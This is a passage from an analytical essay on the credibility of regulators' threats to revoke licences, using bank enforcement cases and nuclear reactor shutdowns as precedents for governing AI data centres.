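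The emails are strong evidence that officials worried about collateral harm, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome, because Treasury officials were reporting what prosecutors had told them and the Justice Department never gave the committee its own records. The full committee did not adopt the report, although Gulf News' *Some banks are too big even for US Justice Department* noted that no member dissented. Holder told the Senate in March 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute, then said two months later that people had misconstrued him. A Treasury official testified that prosecutors had asked how a criminal case might affect the financial system, and that the Treasury could not offer a meaningful assessment. The most definite forecast of disaster in the emails came from a regulator in HSBC's home country.

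HSBC also did well in the bargaining. Holder had presented the deal as final and wanted it public by 14 November, but the parties were still editing it in December. A clause that would have cancelled an executive's whole bonus after a failing compliance score was weakened to make cancellation optional, and to cover only senior executives. The House staff cite an analyst's estimate that the penalty equalled about five weeks of the bank's income, and an article in *The Economist* reporting that HSBC's share price rose on the day of the announcement.

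The British warning covered the threat of revocation as well as revocation itself, presumably because depositors and trading partners might leave a bank as soon as its charter was in doubt. Customers might also leave a data centre early, but their departure would not stop the machines for everyone else, so publicly threatening a data centre would be less risky than threatening a bank.

### The law that requires a hearing

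Regulators have closed a large international bank over crime. In July 1991 authorities in Britain, Luxembourg, the United States and elsewhere shut the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had about $20 billion in assets and had hidden enormous losses. Customers lost heavily, including a Scottish island council that lost £23 million. But the bank was insolvent, so keeping it open would only have postponed the losses.

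The following year Congress tried to make it harder for regulators to overlook money laundering, with a rule that is now part of the U.S. Code's *Violation of provisions of chapter*. If a court convicts a national bank of money laundering, the Comptroller must announce an intention to terminate its charter and schedule a hearing. After a conviction for certain Bank Secrecy Act offences, the Comptroller may choose to do the same. The plea that prosecutors considered for HSBC would have left that choice to the Comptroller.

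When a bank is convicted of money laundering, the law requires the Comptroller to hold a hearing on revoking its charter, but not to revoke it. The Comptroller has to consider how much senior executives knew, whether the bank had policies against the offence, whether it cooperated, what it has fixed since, and whether the local community would still have adequate banking services. The last factor is the only one that covers collateral harm, and the list does not mention the stability of the financial system. The law exempts a buyer who acquires the bank in good faith, so a convicted bank's owners could sell it before the Comptroller decided.

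No large bank has lost its charter under the 1992 law. The procedure for charter-revocation hearings was still in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, in June 2026. But prosecutors can keep a bank out of these hearings by choosing a different charge, as in the TD Bank case.

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, did not monitor 92 per cent of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, and three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through it. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, which is a separate offence from money laundering. Its holding company pleaded guilty to the Bank Secrecy Act offences, but the law on charters does not apply to holding companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) argued in a letter to the attorney general that prosecutors had arranged the charges to spare the bank a public hearing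 on its charter.

The Department of Justice replied in December 2024 that it had consulted the OCC, two other American regulators and the Canadian supervisor before choosing the charges. It listed eleven factors that prosecutors must weigh, including harm to employees, shareholders and the public, but did not explain why it had charged conspiracy. This does not prove Warren's claim, but the outcome is what one would expect when a rule requires a drastic step after a particular finding. The law requires the Comptroller to hold a hearing after certain convictions, but prosecutors can avoid those convictions by choosing other charges.

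Small banks have less protection from closure. In 2018 the European Central Bank withdrew the licences of Estonia's Versobank and Malta's Pilatus Bank after money-laundering scandals. Each had assets of a few hundred million euros, roughly a thousandth of TD's US assets. The contrast with TD fits the theory that a threat of closure weakens as collateral harm grows, although the European and American authorities applied different laws.

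### Why Standard Chartered believed New York

On 6 August 2012, New York's Department of Financial Services accused another British bank, Standard Chartered, of hiding transactions with Iranian customers. It ordered the bank to appear on 15 August and explain why it should keep its New York branch's licence. The bank's share price fell 16 per cent the next day. Standard Chartered maintained that only about $14 million of the transactions had broken the rules. On 14 August, the day before the hearing, it accepted that the conduct involved at least $250 billion of transactions and agreed to pay $340 million.

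The department's threat was believable for several reasons, even though the department was less than a year old and supervised one branch of a bank that did most of its business in Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

Revoking Standard Chartered's New York licence would have done most of its harm outside New York. A state official therefore had little collateral harm to count as C in the earlier condition, under which a regulator acts only if H + R > C. The bank's own loss would have been large, because banks in Manhattan process most of the world's dollar payments, and a bank trading across Asia needs to make them. But it could have stayed open everywhere else. British officials could call the threat reckless, but they had no say in the New York regulator's decision.

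The department's head, Benjamin Lawsky, could act without the agreement of the federal agencies, which were still investigating. He was running a new agency and had much to gain from showing that it carried out its threats, so R was probably high. He had also set a date for a hearing at which the bank would have to show why it should keep its licence. The hearing would go ahead unless someone acted to stop it.

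The other agencies seem to have taken Lawsky seriously too. The House Financial Services Committee staff found that federal officials hurried later that year to complete the HSBC case before his department could act. One Treasury official called the speed alarming.

Lawsky never had to revoke the licence, so the case doesn't show whether he would have. The bank's share price had already fallen before the hearing, and executives may have settled to stop the fall, even if they thought revocation unlikely. The case also only partly changed the bank's behaviour. In 2014 the department found that Standard Chartered's systems had failed to flag risky payments, fined it another $300 million and suspended dollar clearing for some high-risk customers of its Hong Kong subsidiary.

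The case suggests that a host government would find it easier to close a data centre whose owner and customers are mostly abroad than to threaten a domestic company that serves the country's hospitals and banks. The governments with the most large AI data centres may therefore be the least able to threaten them credibly.

### A year without direct dollar clearing

BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, received a heavier penalty in June 2014. It pleaded guilty to conspiring to break sanctions by moving billions of dollars for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban customers, and agreed to pay $8.97 billion. Lawsky's department also suspended direct dollar clearing through the bank's New York branch for one year in the business lines where most of the violations had occurred. *Clearing* is the processing that completes a payment between banks. The suspension mainly targeted the financing of oil, gas and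 other commodities from offices such as Paris and Geneva.

French ministers, and President Hollande in a letter to President Obama, had objected to the size of the expected penalty. The authorities designed the suspension to reduce the danger to others. It applied to particular business lines and began six months after the announcement, and customers could still make dollar payments through other banks. BNP Paribas lost €4.3 billion that quarter and kept its dividend unchanged.

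This suspended permission for only one activity, and it was believable partly because the affected customers had alternatives and time to switch to them. That also made it milder than it sounds. An oil trader whose payments took a different route through the banking system for a year would hardly have noticed, and the fine was most of the punishment.

BNP Paribas was one of several large banks that pleaded guilty without setting off a crisis. Credit Suisse had pleaded guilty a month earlier to helping Americans evade tax, and five more large banking companies pleaded guilty to market-rigging offences in 2015. Regulators had allowed the banks to keep their licences, and none of the offences triggered the revocation hearing under the 1992 law. British authorities may still have been right to fear the threat of revocation in HSBC's case in 2012, but the later cases showed that a bank could survive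 a conviction by itself when the agencies coordinated beforehand.

### Growth caps

The best-known growth cap followed a scandal at Wells Fargo, one of the four largest American banks. To meet sales targets, its employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The cap applied to average assets over two quarters, so a single day above it would not be a violation.

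The order set no end date for the cap. Wells Fargo had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management, get its plans approved, carry them out and commission an independent review. The board also agreed to replace four directors. In 2018 the bank said it expected to operate under the cap into the first part of 2019. The Federal Reserve lifted it on 3 June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it.

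Analysts at Wolfe Research estimated that the cap had cost Wells Fargo $540 billion in deposit growth by 2024, according to Banking Dive. If the bank had earned 1 per cent a year on those deposits, an illustrative rate, it would have made $5.4 billion a year, well above the $3 billion it paid in 2020 to settle federal criminal and civil investigations of the same scandal. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's stayed below $2 trillion.

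Customers whom Wells Fargo turned away could go to another bank, so the asset cap did little collateral harm even as it cost the company more. The cap also stayed in place until the regulator lifted it, so the regulator didn't have to keep making a painful decision. With revocation, delay usually helps the licensee.

The cap conflicted with the public interest once. When the government began emergency lending to small businesses in April 2020, Wells Fargo had little room under the cap to make the loans. The Federal Reserve did not count these loans toward the cap, but required the bank to give up the profits it made on them. It could make this exception and keep the rest of the cap because a growth limit is easy to adjust, which is not true of a charter revocation.

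The OCC capped the combined assets of TD Bank's two American banks at their level on 30 September 2024, about $434 billion, but the parent company in Canada can keep growing. American Banker's *TD Bank settlement shows that asset caps are here to stay* explains that the OCC deliberately used growth limits on banks that failed to fix known problems. The OCC also restricted new business and required the board to certify, before any dividend, that the bank had the money to fix its problems. As at Wells Fargo, the cap is based on the balance sheet on a set date, so others can check whether the regulator enforces it.

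The TD order goes further than the Wells Fargo order. According to ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty*, if the bank misses its deadline, the OCC can make it shrink by up to 7 per cent, and by up to another 7 per cent for each further year of delay. The first reduction could be up to $30 billion, and three full reductions would shrink the bank to about $349 billion. Each step is small enough for the OCC to impose without causing a crisis, and the bank can stop the reductions by complying with the order.

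In response, TD planned to sell some low-earning American assets to make room for more profitable lending under the cap. Before the settlement, it had wanted to open 150 branches by 2027. According to Head Topics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts*, in December 2026 it planned to open 100 by the end of 2028 if regulators agreed. It spent $561 million on American anti-money-laundering repairs in 2026 and expected to finish management's part of the work in 2027, after which it would still have to show that the changes last. The parent company still earned C$4.2 billion in its latest quarter. Regulators are willing to cap one subsidiary partly because doing so hurts a large group without endangering it.

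Both banks took years to comply, although each month under the cap cost them money. Poor record-keeping in a large bank may take that long to repair, or shareholders may tolerate the losses for longer than regulators hope. A cap is also much too slow for an emergency, because it lets all existing activity continue. A cap on a data centre would limit the number of chips but would not stop a dangerous training run on those already installed. It would, however, become costly sooner than it did for Wells Fargo, because AI companies are expanding their computing power much faster than banks expand their balance sheets.

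### The bank that was not capped

In October 2026 the Treasury and the OCC imposed combined penalties of about $1.21 billion on Bank of America, the second-largest American bank. The bank admitted wilfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and the OCC's fine was the largest in the agency's history. The settlement also requires a search of past transactions and independent reviews, according to NDTV Profit's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty*. Unlike TD, Bank of America faces no growth cap under the settlement, according to the Freedom Bunker blog post *Bank Of America Fined $1.2 Billion For Failing To Report $5 Billion* (2026).

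The OCC (2024) had already ordered the bank in December 2024 to correct its monitoring, without fining it. The order was enforceable, but more than a year later the bank was still failing to send suspicious activity to investigators. The violation continued until regulators imposed a financial penalty.

The fine may still have been too small to deter. The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that investigators found the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. If the saving was $500 million, a bank that saw less than a 41 per cent chance of having to pay the $1.21 billion penalty would have expected to gain from underspending.

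Size alone does not explain why Bank of America escaped a cap and the smaller TD did not. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) ranked TD as the country's tenth-largest bank, with $367 billion in assets at the end of 2023. But the Federal Reserve had capped Wells Fargo when it was five times that size, and TD had been convicted of crimes. Enforcement policy had also changed. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted $940 million in American money-laundering and sanctions penalties in 2025, down from $3.55 billion in 2024. A bank deciding whether to break the rules would therefore have to guess who will be in charge when regulators find out.

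### Closing a bank by formula

Regulators close banks, and American law sometimes leaves them little choice. In the 1980s, regulators let hundreds of insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and many lost more money. Congress responded in 1991 with *prompt corrective action*, a set of mandatory steps that begin when a bank's capital falls below fixed thresholds. Capital is what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets at their recorded value and repaid its debts.

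The table uses the simplest measure, capital as a percentage of total assets. Other measures, which count risky assets more heavily, can move a bank down the scale sooner.

| Category | Capital ratio | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No restriction |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and new branches |
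| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by ordering a share sale or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a slightly broader definition of capital | The regulator must put the bank into the hands of a receiver or conservator within 90 days, unless it and the deposit insurer agree on something better |

This is an enforcement pyramid that leaves the regulator little discretion. The bank knows which step comes next, and the regulator needs a documented reason to avoid closure. For small banks, the threat of closure is believable. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and winds up failed banks, dealt with 465 failures between 2008 and 2012.

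The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2011 that these early steps had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund. A bank's capital tends to fall only after bad loans have already damaged the bank. A formula based on capital also does not detect misconduct, since a bank that launders money may have plenty of capital.

Large banks have mostly avoided the last row. During the 2008 financial crisis, the government put $45 billion each into Citigroup and Bank of America, so regulators never had to decide whether to apply the formula to them. The largest American bank to fail, Washington Mutual, had about $300 billion in assets. Regulators closed it one evening in September 2008, after depositors had withdrawn billions. JPMorgan Chase bought it immediately and opened the branches the next morning. Shareholders and bondholders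 took heavy losses, but customers kept their accounts. Such a closure is only possible if another company can take over the business at once.

### Plans for an orderly failure

After 2008, Congress required the largest banks to prepare *resolution plans*, often called living wills. Each bank must explain how a court could wind it up under ordinary bankruptcy law without serious damage to the financial system. It must also identify which of its services others depend on, how these would keep running, and which parts of the bank a buyer could separate from the rest. A good plan reduces C before any violation or failure, so it makes the threat of closure more credible without raising the penalty.

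In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that the resolution plans of five banks were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The five were Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. The FDIC alone also rejected Goldman Sachs's plan, and the Federal Reserve alone rejected Morgan Stanley's. The five banks had until October to correct the faults.

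Four of the five banks corrected their plans. In December 2016 the regulators decided that the fifth, Wells Fargo, had not done enough to simplify its legal structure or secure its shared internal services. They barred it from setting up new international banking units and from buying any non-bank subsidiary. If its next plan, due by the end of March 2017, also fell short, they would cap the assets of its non-bank businesses, and after two years they could force it to sell some of them. Wells Fargo submitted a corrected plan, and the regulators removed the restrictions in April 2017.

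The whole episode took about a year, compared with more than seven for the later growth cap. The faults were specific, the first restriction was mild, and Wells Fargo knew what the next one would be and when it would come. The regulators were also judging a document, and writing a convincing plan for a company's failure is much easier than changing how the company behaves. Nobody could tell from the plan whether officials would follow it in a crisis.

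### What happened in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Prompt corrective action never required anyone to act, because the bank's capital ratios put it in the highest category. The ratios were that high partly because the rules allowed the bank to ignore most of the fall in the market value of its bonds. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next day, three months after the bank had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC.

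Federal insurance covered deposits up to $250,000, and about nine-tenths of the bank's deposits exceeded that limit. On Friday the FDIC announced that uninsured depositors would receive part of their money the following week and a claim for the rest. On Sunday the government instead promised all depositors full access to their money on Monday. It gave the same protection to customers of Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed that day. The FDIC initially estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured deposits at about $16 billion, which it recovered through a special charge, mostly on larger banks.

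Congress had tried to make such a rescue difficult by requiring the approval of two-thirds of the boards of both the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and of the Treasury secretary after consulting the president. Officials obtained all these approvals in a weekend because they feared that businesses would fail to pay their workers and that depositors would run from other regional banks. Like the householders in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, depositors who had ignored the limit on insurance were protected anyway. Lenders who expect such rescues may also charge large banks less, an advantage that economists have tried to measure.

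Shareholders, however, lost their investment, as did some bondholders, and the FDIC removed the senior managers. Throughout, regulators could credibly threaten to close the company, but not to let its customers suffer. A regulator can do the first without the second if someone is willing to pay to protect the customers. The state can protect a bank's customers by creating money or charging other banks, but it can't build a replacement data centre over a weekend.

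Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, had gone through years of scandals, and its regulator, FINMA, had few sanctions between a reprimand and closure. FINMA has no power to fine banks. Between 2012 and 2022 it opened 43 preliminary investigations of Credit Suisse, issued nine reprimands and completed eleven enforcement proceedings, but these did not restore good conduct.

When customers fled Credit Suisse in March 2023, the authorities had a resolution plan ready. It would have wiped out the shareholders and turned some bonds into new capital, leaving the bank open under new ownership. On 19 March the government instead arranged for UBS, the largest Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. It used emergency powers to skip a shareholder vote, guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, and backed very large loans from the central bank. The regulator,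 FINMA, wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds, even though shareholders received something. A Swiss court ruled in 2025 that the write-off had no legal basis, and FINMA appealed.

Karin Keller-Sutter, the finance minister, said that following the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national regulators, reviewed the case later that year and considered the plan a workable alternative. Neither view has been tested. Ministers had a prepared plan and a willing buyer for the failing bank, and they chose the buyer. UBS now has assets worth nearly twice Switzerland's annual output, and the country has no other bank large enough to take it over.

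## How nuclear regulators have shut down power plants

A nuclear power plant resembles a large data centre more closely than a bank does, because it is a single site that cost billions of dollars and its customers can usually get electricity from other plants when it stops. Since the 1980s, regulators in several countries have kept reactors shut down for months or years over sleeping operators, poor records, forged test results and weak security. But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is not known to have revoked the licence of an operating power reactor for safety violations. In the cases below, the owners kept their licences and most of the reactors eventually ran again.

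### How a finding becomes a shutdown order

Since 2000 the NRC has rated every operating reactor each quarter under its Reactor Oversight Process. Its inspectors, some of whom work at the plant full time, write up the problems they find. Owners also report nearly two dozen performance indicators, according to *Reactor Performance* (2024), the anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear's record of every reactor's ratings.

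The NRC gives each finding a colour for its importance to safety or security: green for very low, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. It uses the colours and indicators to place the reactor in one of five columns, described in the May 2026 edition of its assessment manual (NRC, 2026).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | What the NRC does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Green results only, or white findings that the owner identified itself | Routine inspections |
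| 2 | White results | An extra inspection and a meeting with the owner |
| 3 | One yellow result | A wider inspection, and an independent look at how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow results, or one red | A still larger inspection, and a letter recording what the owner must fix. The NRC may order a shutdown |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the owner can or will run the plant safely | A shutdown order. The commissioners meet the owner's managers before any restart |

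The letter is the only one of these actions that the manual requires for a reactor in Column 4. The reactor stays in the column until inspectors have checked every commitment in the letter, even if the original findings are closed. The manual warns that real improvement typically takes longer than several quarters.

The NRC must order a shutdown if it places a reactor in Column 5, but it appears never to have placed one there. It may be avoiding that finding, much as prosecutors can choose charges that spare a bank a charter hearing. The column may also be empty simply because reactors in very bad condition have usually stopped running already. The NRC supervises those reactors under a separate procedure with a restart checklist, as it did with Davis-Besse in Ohio and Fort Calhoun in Nebraska.

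Few reactors come close to these measures. Davies (2026) reports in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that 90 of the 95 operating reactors were in the top performance column for 2025 and the other five were in the second.

Moving a plant into the middle columns can change how its owner behaves, even without a shutdown order. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, reports that the owner of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona at first blamed its falling ratings on isolated events and statistical flukes. Extra inspections found more such events, and the owner replaced the plant's senior managers as the reactors dropped into the third and fourth columns. According to Power Magazine, Arkansas Nuclear One came under closer supervision in March 2015 after two yellow findings, one for weak flood protection and one for a 2013 accident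 with heavy equipment. It spent about three years in Column 4 and kept generating electricity.

The system became more lenient in 2026. In the NRC's 2024 manual, three white results at once in the same area of safety could put a reactor in Column 3. The 2026 edition requires a yellow result. In March the commissioners also voted for changes that, with others already made or proposed, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency cites 25 years of safe operation and better performance by the industry. *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, puts the cut in security inspections at 50 per cent. Fewer inspections lower the chance of detection, p in the earlier formula.

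### Fines, orders and automatic shutdowns

The NRC can impose fines of up to $372,240 per violation for each day the violation continues (NRC, 2026; eCFR). At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $960,000 a day from selling electricity. Each day out of service therefore costs the owner more than two and a half times the largest daily fine for one violation, before subtracting the savings on fuel.

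The NRC does not try to close this gap. In its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) says it does not intend fines to put a licensee out of business or make it unable to operate safely. To stop an activity, the agency issues an order. It does not normally fine a reactor owner for a coloured finding unless the violation had actual consequences. Deliberate violations and false reports go through a separate process with four severity levels. The usual outcomes for the top three levels are no fine, a standard fine or twice the standard fine. An owner that finds and quickly corrects its own violation often pays nothing.

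The NRC can order a licence changed, suspended or revoked. It usually offers the owner a hearing first, but it can make the order effective immediately if safety or security requires it, or if the violation was deliberate. The owner then argues its case while the reactor is off, so it gains nothing by stalling, a tactic that can make revocation slow elsewhere.

The policy also says staff must consult the commissioners before any action that requires weighing the safety or security effects of not operating a plant against the hazards of letting it run. This comparison is sensible because a blackout can kill people, and it does not include the owner's lost revenue.

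Many shutdowns need no order from the regulator. A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment that has to work while the reactor runs. If one of a plant's two emergency diesel generators fails, a typical licence gives the operator 72 hours to repair it, then six hours to shut the reactor down. Because the licence already requires the shutdown, the NRC would have to act to prevent it.

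The NRC sometimes issues a "notice of enforcement discretion", which lets a reactor keep running briefly when its technical specifications would require it to shut down. According to the NRC's list of these notices, the recipients in 2014 included Diablo Canyon in California and Millstone in Connecticut. The agency refused one to Wolf Creek in Kansas in October 2013. A rule with a short, published exception seems to survive pressure better than a rule with none, because officials have a small concession to offer.

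### Revocation, and the power to run the plant

The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC revoke a licence for false statements, for failing to operate a plant as the licence requires, or for breaking the agency's rules. The agency did not revoke a licence after the most serious American accident, in March 1979, when about half the core of Unit 2 melted at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. The next day William Lochstet, a local petitioner, asked the NRC to suspend or revoke other reactors' licences as well, arguing that the accident had disproved the safety calculations the agency had relied on to grant them. His petition appears in the NRC's *Suspension of All Operating Licenses (Generic Letter 79-64)* (1979). The agency did not shut down the whole industry, but it kept the plant's undamaged Unit 1 shut for six and a half years.

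Revocation would also be an awkward way to stop a reactor. The fuel stays radioactive and needs cooling and guards for years, so the regulator wants the owner to remain legally responsible for it. The NRC normally changes the licence of a closed reactor so that the owner may possess the fuel but not run the plant. A data centre needs less care once the power is off, but somebody still has to account for the chips. An owner licensed only to store them may be easier to supervise than one with no licence.

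In 1954 Congress also planned for the possibility that a town might depend on a reactor whose owner no longer deserved a licence. Under Section 188 of the Act, now *42 USC 2238*, if the NRC has revoked a plant's licence but "public convenience and necessity" requires the plant to keep running, the agency may "order that possession be taken of and such facility be operated". It must first consult the state or federal agency with authority over the plant. The government can run the plant for as long as necessary, or until a licence to operate it takes effect, and must pay just compensation for using it.

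This lowers the collateral harm, C, in the earlier theory, but the owner still loses control. Customers keep their electricity while a new operator applies for a licence. The owner's compensation, which is something like rent, softens the penalty somewhat.

The government appears never to have used section 188. Congress wrote it when the Atomic Energy Commission both regulated private reactors and made material for nuclear weapons, which is why the section also mentions the Commission's "production program". Congress split up the Commission in 1974, and the NRC inherited its regulatory work. The NRC has inspectors but no company ready to run a power station, so it would have to rely on the plant's own employees or another utility. Section 188 also helps only when the problem is the owner, because a new operator should not run an unsafe reactor either.

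That last limit may matter less for data centres. If a company has lied about its training runs, the building and the chips are still sound, and an appointed operator could keep serving the customers.

### Four long shutdowns

| Plant | Reason | Time off | Cost to the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania | Operators slept on duty | Unit 2: March 1987 to spring 1989. Unit 3: March 1987 to late 1989 | $1.25 million fine, and about $131 million to the plant's co-owners |
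| Millstone, Connecticut | The plant did not match its licence, and managers mistreated staff who complained | Unit 3: March 1996 to July 1998. Unit 2: February 1996 to May 1999. Unit 1 never restarted | $2.1 million fine, $10 million after criminal pleas, and more than $1 billion in repairs and replacement electricity |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | Acid had eaten a cavity in the reactor's lid | February 2002 to March 2004 | $5.45 million fine, $28 million to settle a criminal case, and roughly $600 million in repairs and replacement electricity |
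| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan | Weak security | Ban from April 2021 to December 2023 | Lost output, which the owner has valued at around ¥100 billion a year for one reactor |

The fines were tiny compared with the cost of the shutdowns. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's fine, the largest it had ever proposed, was less than 1 per cent of what the shutdown cost.

### Peach Bottom and Millstone

On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down both reactors at Peach Bottom immediately. The agency had learned that control-room operators regularly slept or ignored their instruments on night shifts, and that supervisors tolerated it. The order was based on this conduct, not on faulty equipment. The company had to show that it could manage the plant before restarting the reactors.

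Philadelphia Electric retrained its operators and replaced managers, and its chief executive and president left in 1988. The NRC fined individual operators as well as the company. The shutdown also harmed other utilities, which owned more than half of the plant and lost their share of its electricity through no fault of their own. But they had contracts and lawyers, and they recovered part of their loss by suing Philadelphia Electric, which settled in 1992.

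Millstone's owner, Northeast Utilities, shut down its reactors itself as the NRC asked more questions. An engineer, George Galatis, had complained that the company was moving all of a reactor's fuel into a cooling pool at once, which the plant's safety analysis did not allow. *Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. Inspectors then found many more places where the plant no longer matched the documents its licences were based on.

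In June 1996 the NRC put the three reactors in a category that needed a vote of the commissioners to restart. It also ordered the company to hire one outside firm to check the repairs and another to oversee its treatment of employees who raised concerns. The commissioners approved the restart of Unit 3 in June 1998 and of Unit 2 in April 1999. The company decided that Unit 1, the oldest, was not worth repairing.

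Connecticut had relied heavily on Millstone, and another of the state's reactors also stopped in 1996. Utilities imported electricity and started up other generators, and the region avoided major blackouts. No regulator took the plant from its owner, Northeast Utilities, but the shutdown had cost the company money, and in 2001 it sold the plant to Dominion, another power company, for about $1.3 billion.

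### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse case shows how a regulator can persuade itself not to order a shutdown. In spring 2001 engineers found dangerous cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Oconee plant in South Carolina. If a tube broke off, the reactor would quickly lose cooling water. In August the NRC asked owners of similar reactors to explain how they would check for cracks, and it wanted the most vulnerable reactors inspected by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refuelling stop at the end of March 2002.

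NRC staff doubted that it was safe to keep running Davis-Besse and drafted an order to shut the reactor down, but never issued it. In late November 2001 they accepted a compromise under which FirstEnergy would shut it down on 16 February 2002 and run it at a slightly lower temperature until then. This gave FirstEnergy 47 extra days. At an illustrative price of $30 per megawatt-hour, the 880-megawatt reactor would have earned about $30 million in that time.

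In March 2002 workers repairing the cracked tubes found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the lid. Only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick still held back the cooling water, at a pressure it was not designed to withstand. The NRC later estimated that there had been about a 0.6 per cent chance of core damage in the year before the shutdown.

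The agency's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced the decision to wait. He also found that staff had behaved as if they needed absolute proof of danger before acting, when the law let them act if they lacked reasonable assurance of safety. Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected the criticism and said staff had based their decision on safety.

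The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the case in 2004 and put less weight on the owner's finances and more on the lack of a procedure. The NRC had no guidance for deciding when to order a shutdown, so staff used guidance meant for owners who wanted to change their licences. They also relied on a flawed estimate of the risk. The two reports are compatible, because without a fixed standard of proof the staff had to argue the case for closure, and the cost of closing was much easier to calculate than the danger of waiting.

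FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading accounts of its earlier inspections. It admitted this in a 2006 deferred prosecution agreement, the type of settlement HSBC reached with American prosecutors.

The rating system also missed the problem at Davis-Besse. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*, the plant had only green results in the first quarter of 2002, when it shut down, and appeared to be among the best-run reactors in the Midwest, so a sanction that depended on its rating would not have been triggered.

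It is unclear whether a stricter regulator would have found the cavity, because the staff were worried about cracks and did not know about the corrosion. But they agreed to wait even though they considered the danger serious enough to draft an order, the grid could do without the reactor, and the cost to the owner was thousands of times smaller than the value of Washington Mutual or Wells Fargo.

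### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, has seven reactors and is the largest nuclear plant in the world by capacity. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owns it and also ran Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactors melted down after the 2011 tsunami. All seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had stopped by March 2012. Japan's new Nuclear Regulation Authority gave Units 6 and 7 safety clearance in 2017, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

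In September 2020 a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the plant's control room, and inspectors later found that intruder-detection equipment had been out of order for long periods. In April 2021 the regulator barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so it could not load a reactor. The ban lasted until December 2023, when the regulator decided TEPCO had corrected the faults.

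The plant did not restart as soon as the ban ended. TEPCO also sought the consent of the surrounding region, and the governor of Niigata approved the restart in late 2025, according to *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Power Plant Resumes Commercial Operation* (2026), a personal blog. TEPCO started Unit 6 on 21 January 2026. According to Jiji Press' *TEPCO to Start Commercial Operations of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Reactor* (2026), the reactor had to stop again shortly afterwards, and TEPCO postponed commercial operation twice.

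Unit 6 has been selling electricity since 16 April 2026 (Dalton, 2026, *Japan's Kashiwazaki Kariwa-6 Resumes Commercial Operation After More Than 14 Years Offline*). The U.S. Energy Information Administration (2026) expects it to produce 9,500 gigawatt-hours a year and gives 2029–2030 as the date Unit 7 will return. TEPCO has not decided the future of the other five units, though it may dismantle Units 1 and 2 (American Nuclear Society, 2026, *TEPCO restarts Kashiwazaki Kariwa Unit 6*).

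This ban cost far less than stopping seven running reactors would have. Japan had already managed without the plant for nine years, and without regional consent TEPCO might not have restarted it before 2024 anyway. The case is good evidence that a regulator will hold back a restart for a breach of security rules that has injured nobody, but it is little evidence of whether the same regulator would have shut down a plant that Tokyo was using.

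### Korea and France

Regulators in South Korea and France stopped reactors when their countries badly needed the electricity.

In May 2013 Korea's Nuclear Safety and Security Commission discovered that suppliers had forged the test certificates for control cables, which carry signals to safety equipment in an accident. It ordered two running reactors to stop, kept a third from restarting after maintenance and withheld approval for a new one. Other reactors were off for different reasons, so at one point ten of the country's 23 were out of service. The government restricted air conditioning in public buildings that summer and pressed large companies to use less electricity. The commission allowed the three existing reactors to restart in January 2014, after their operator replaced the cables.

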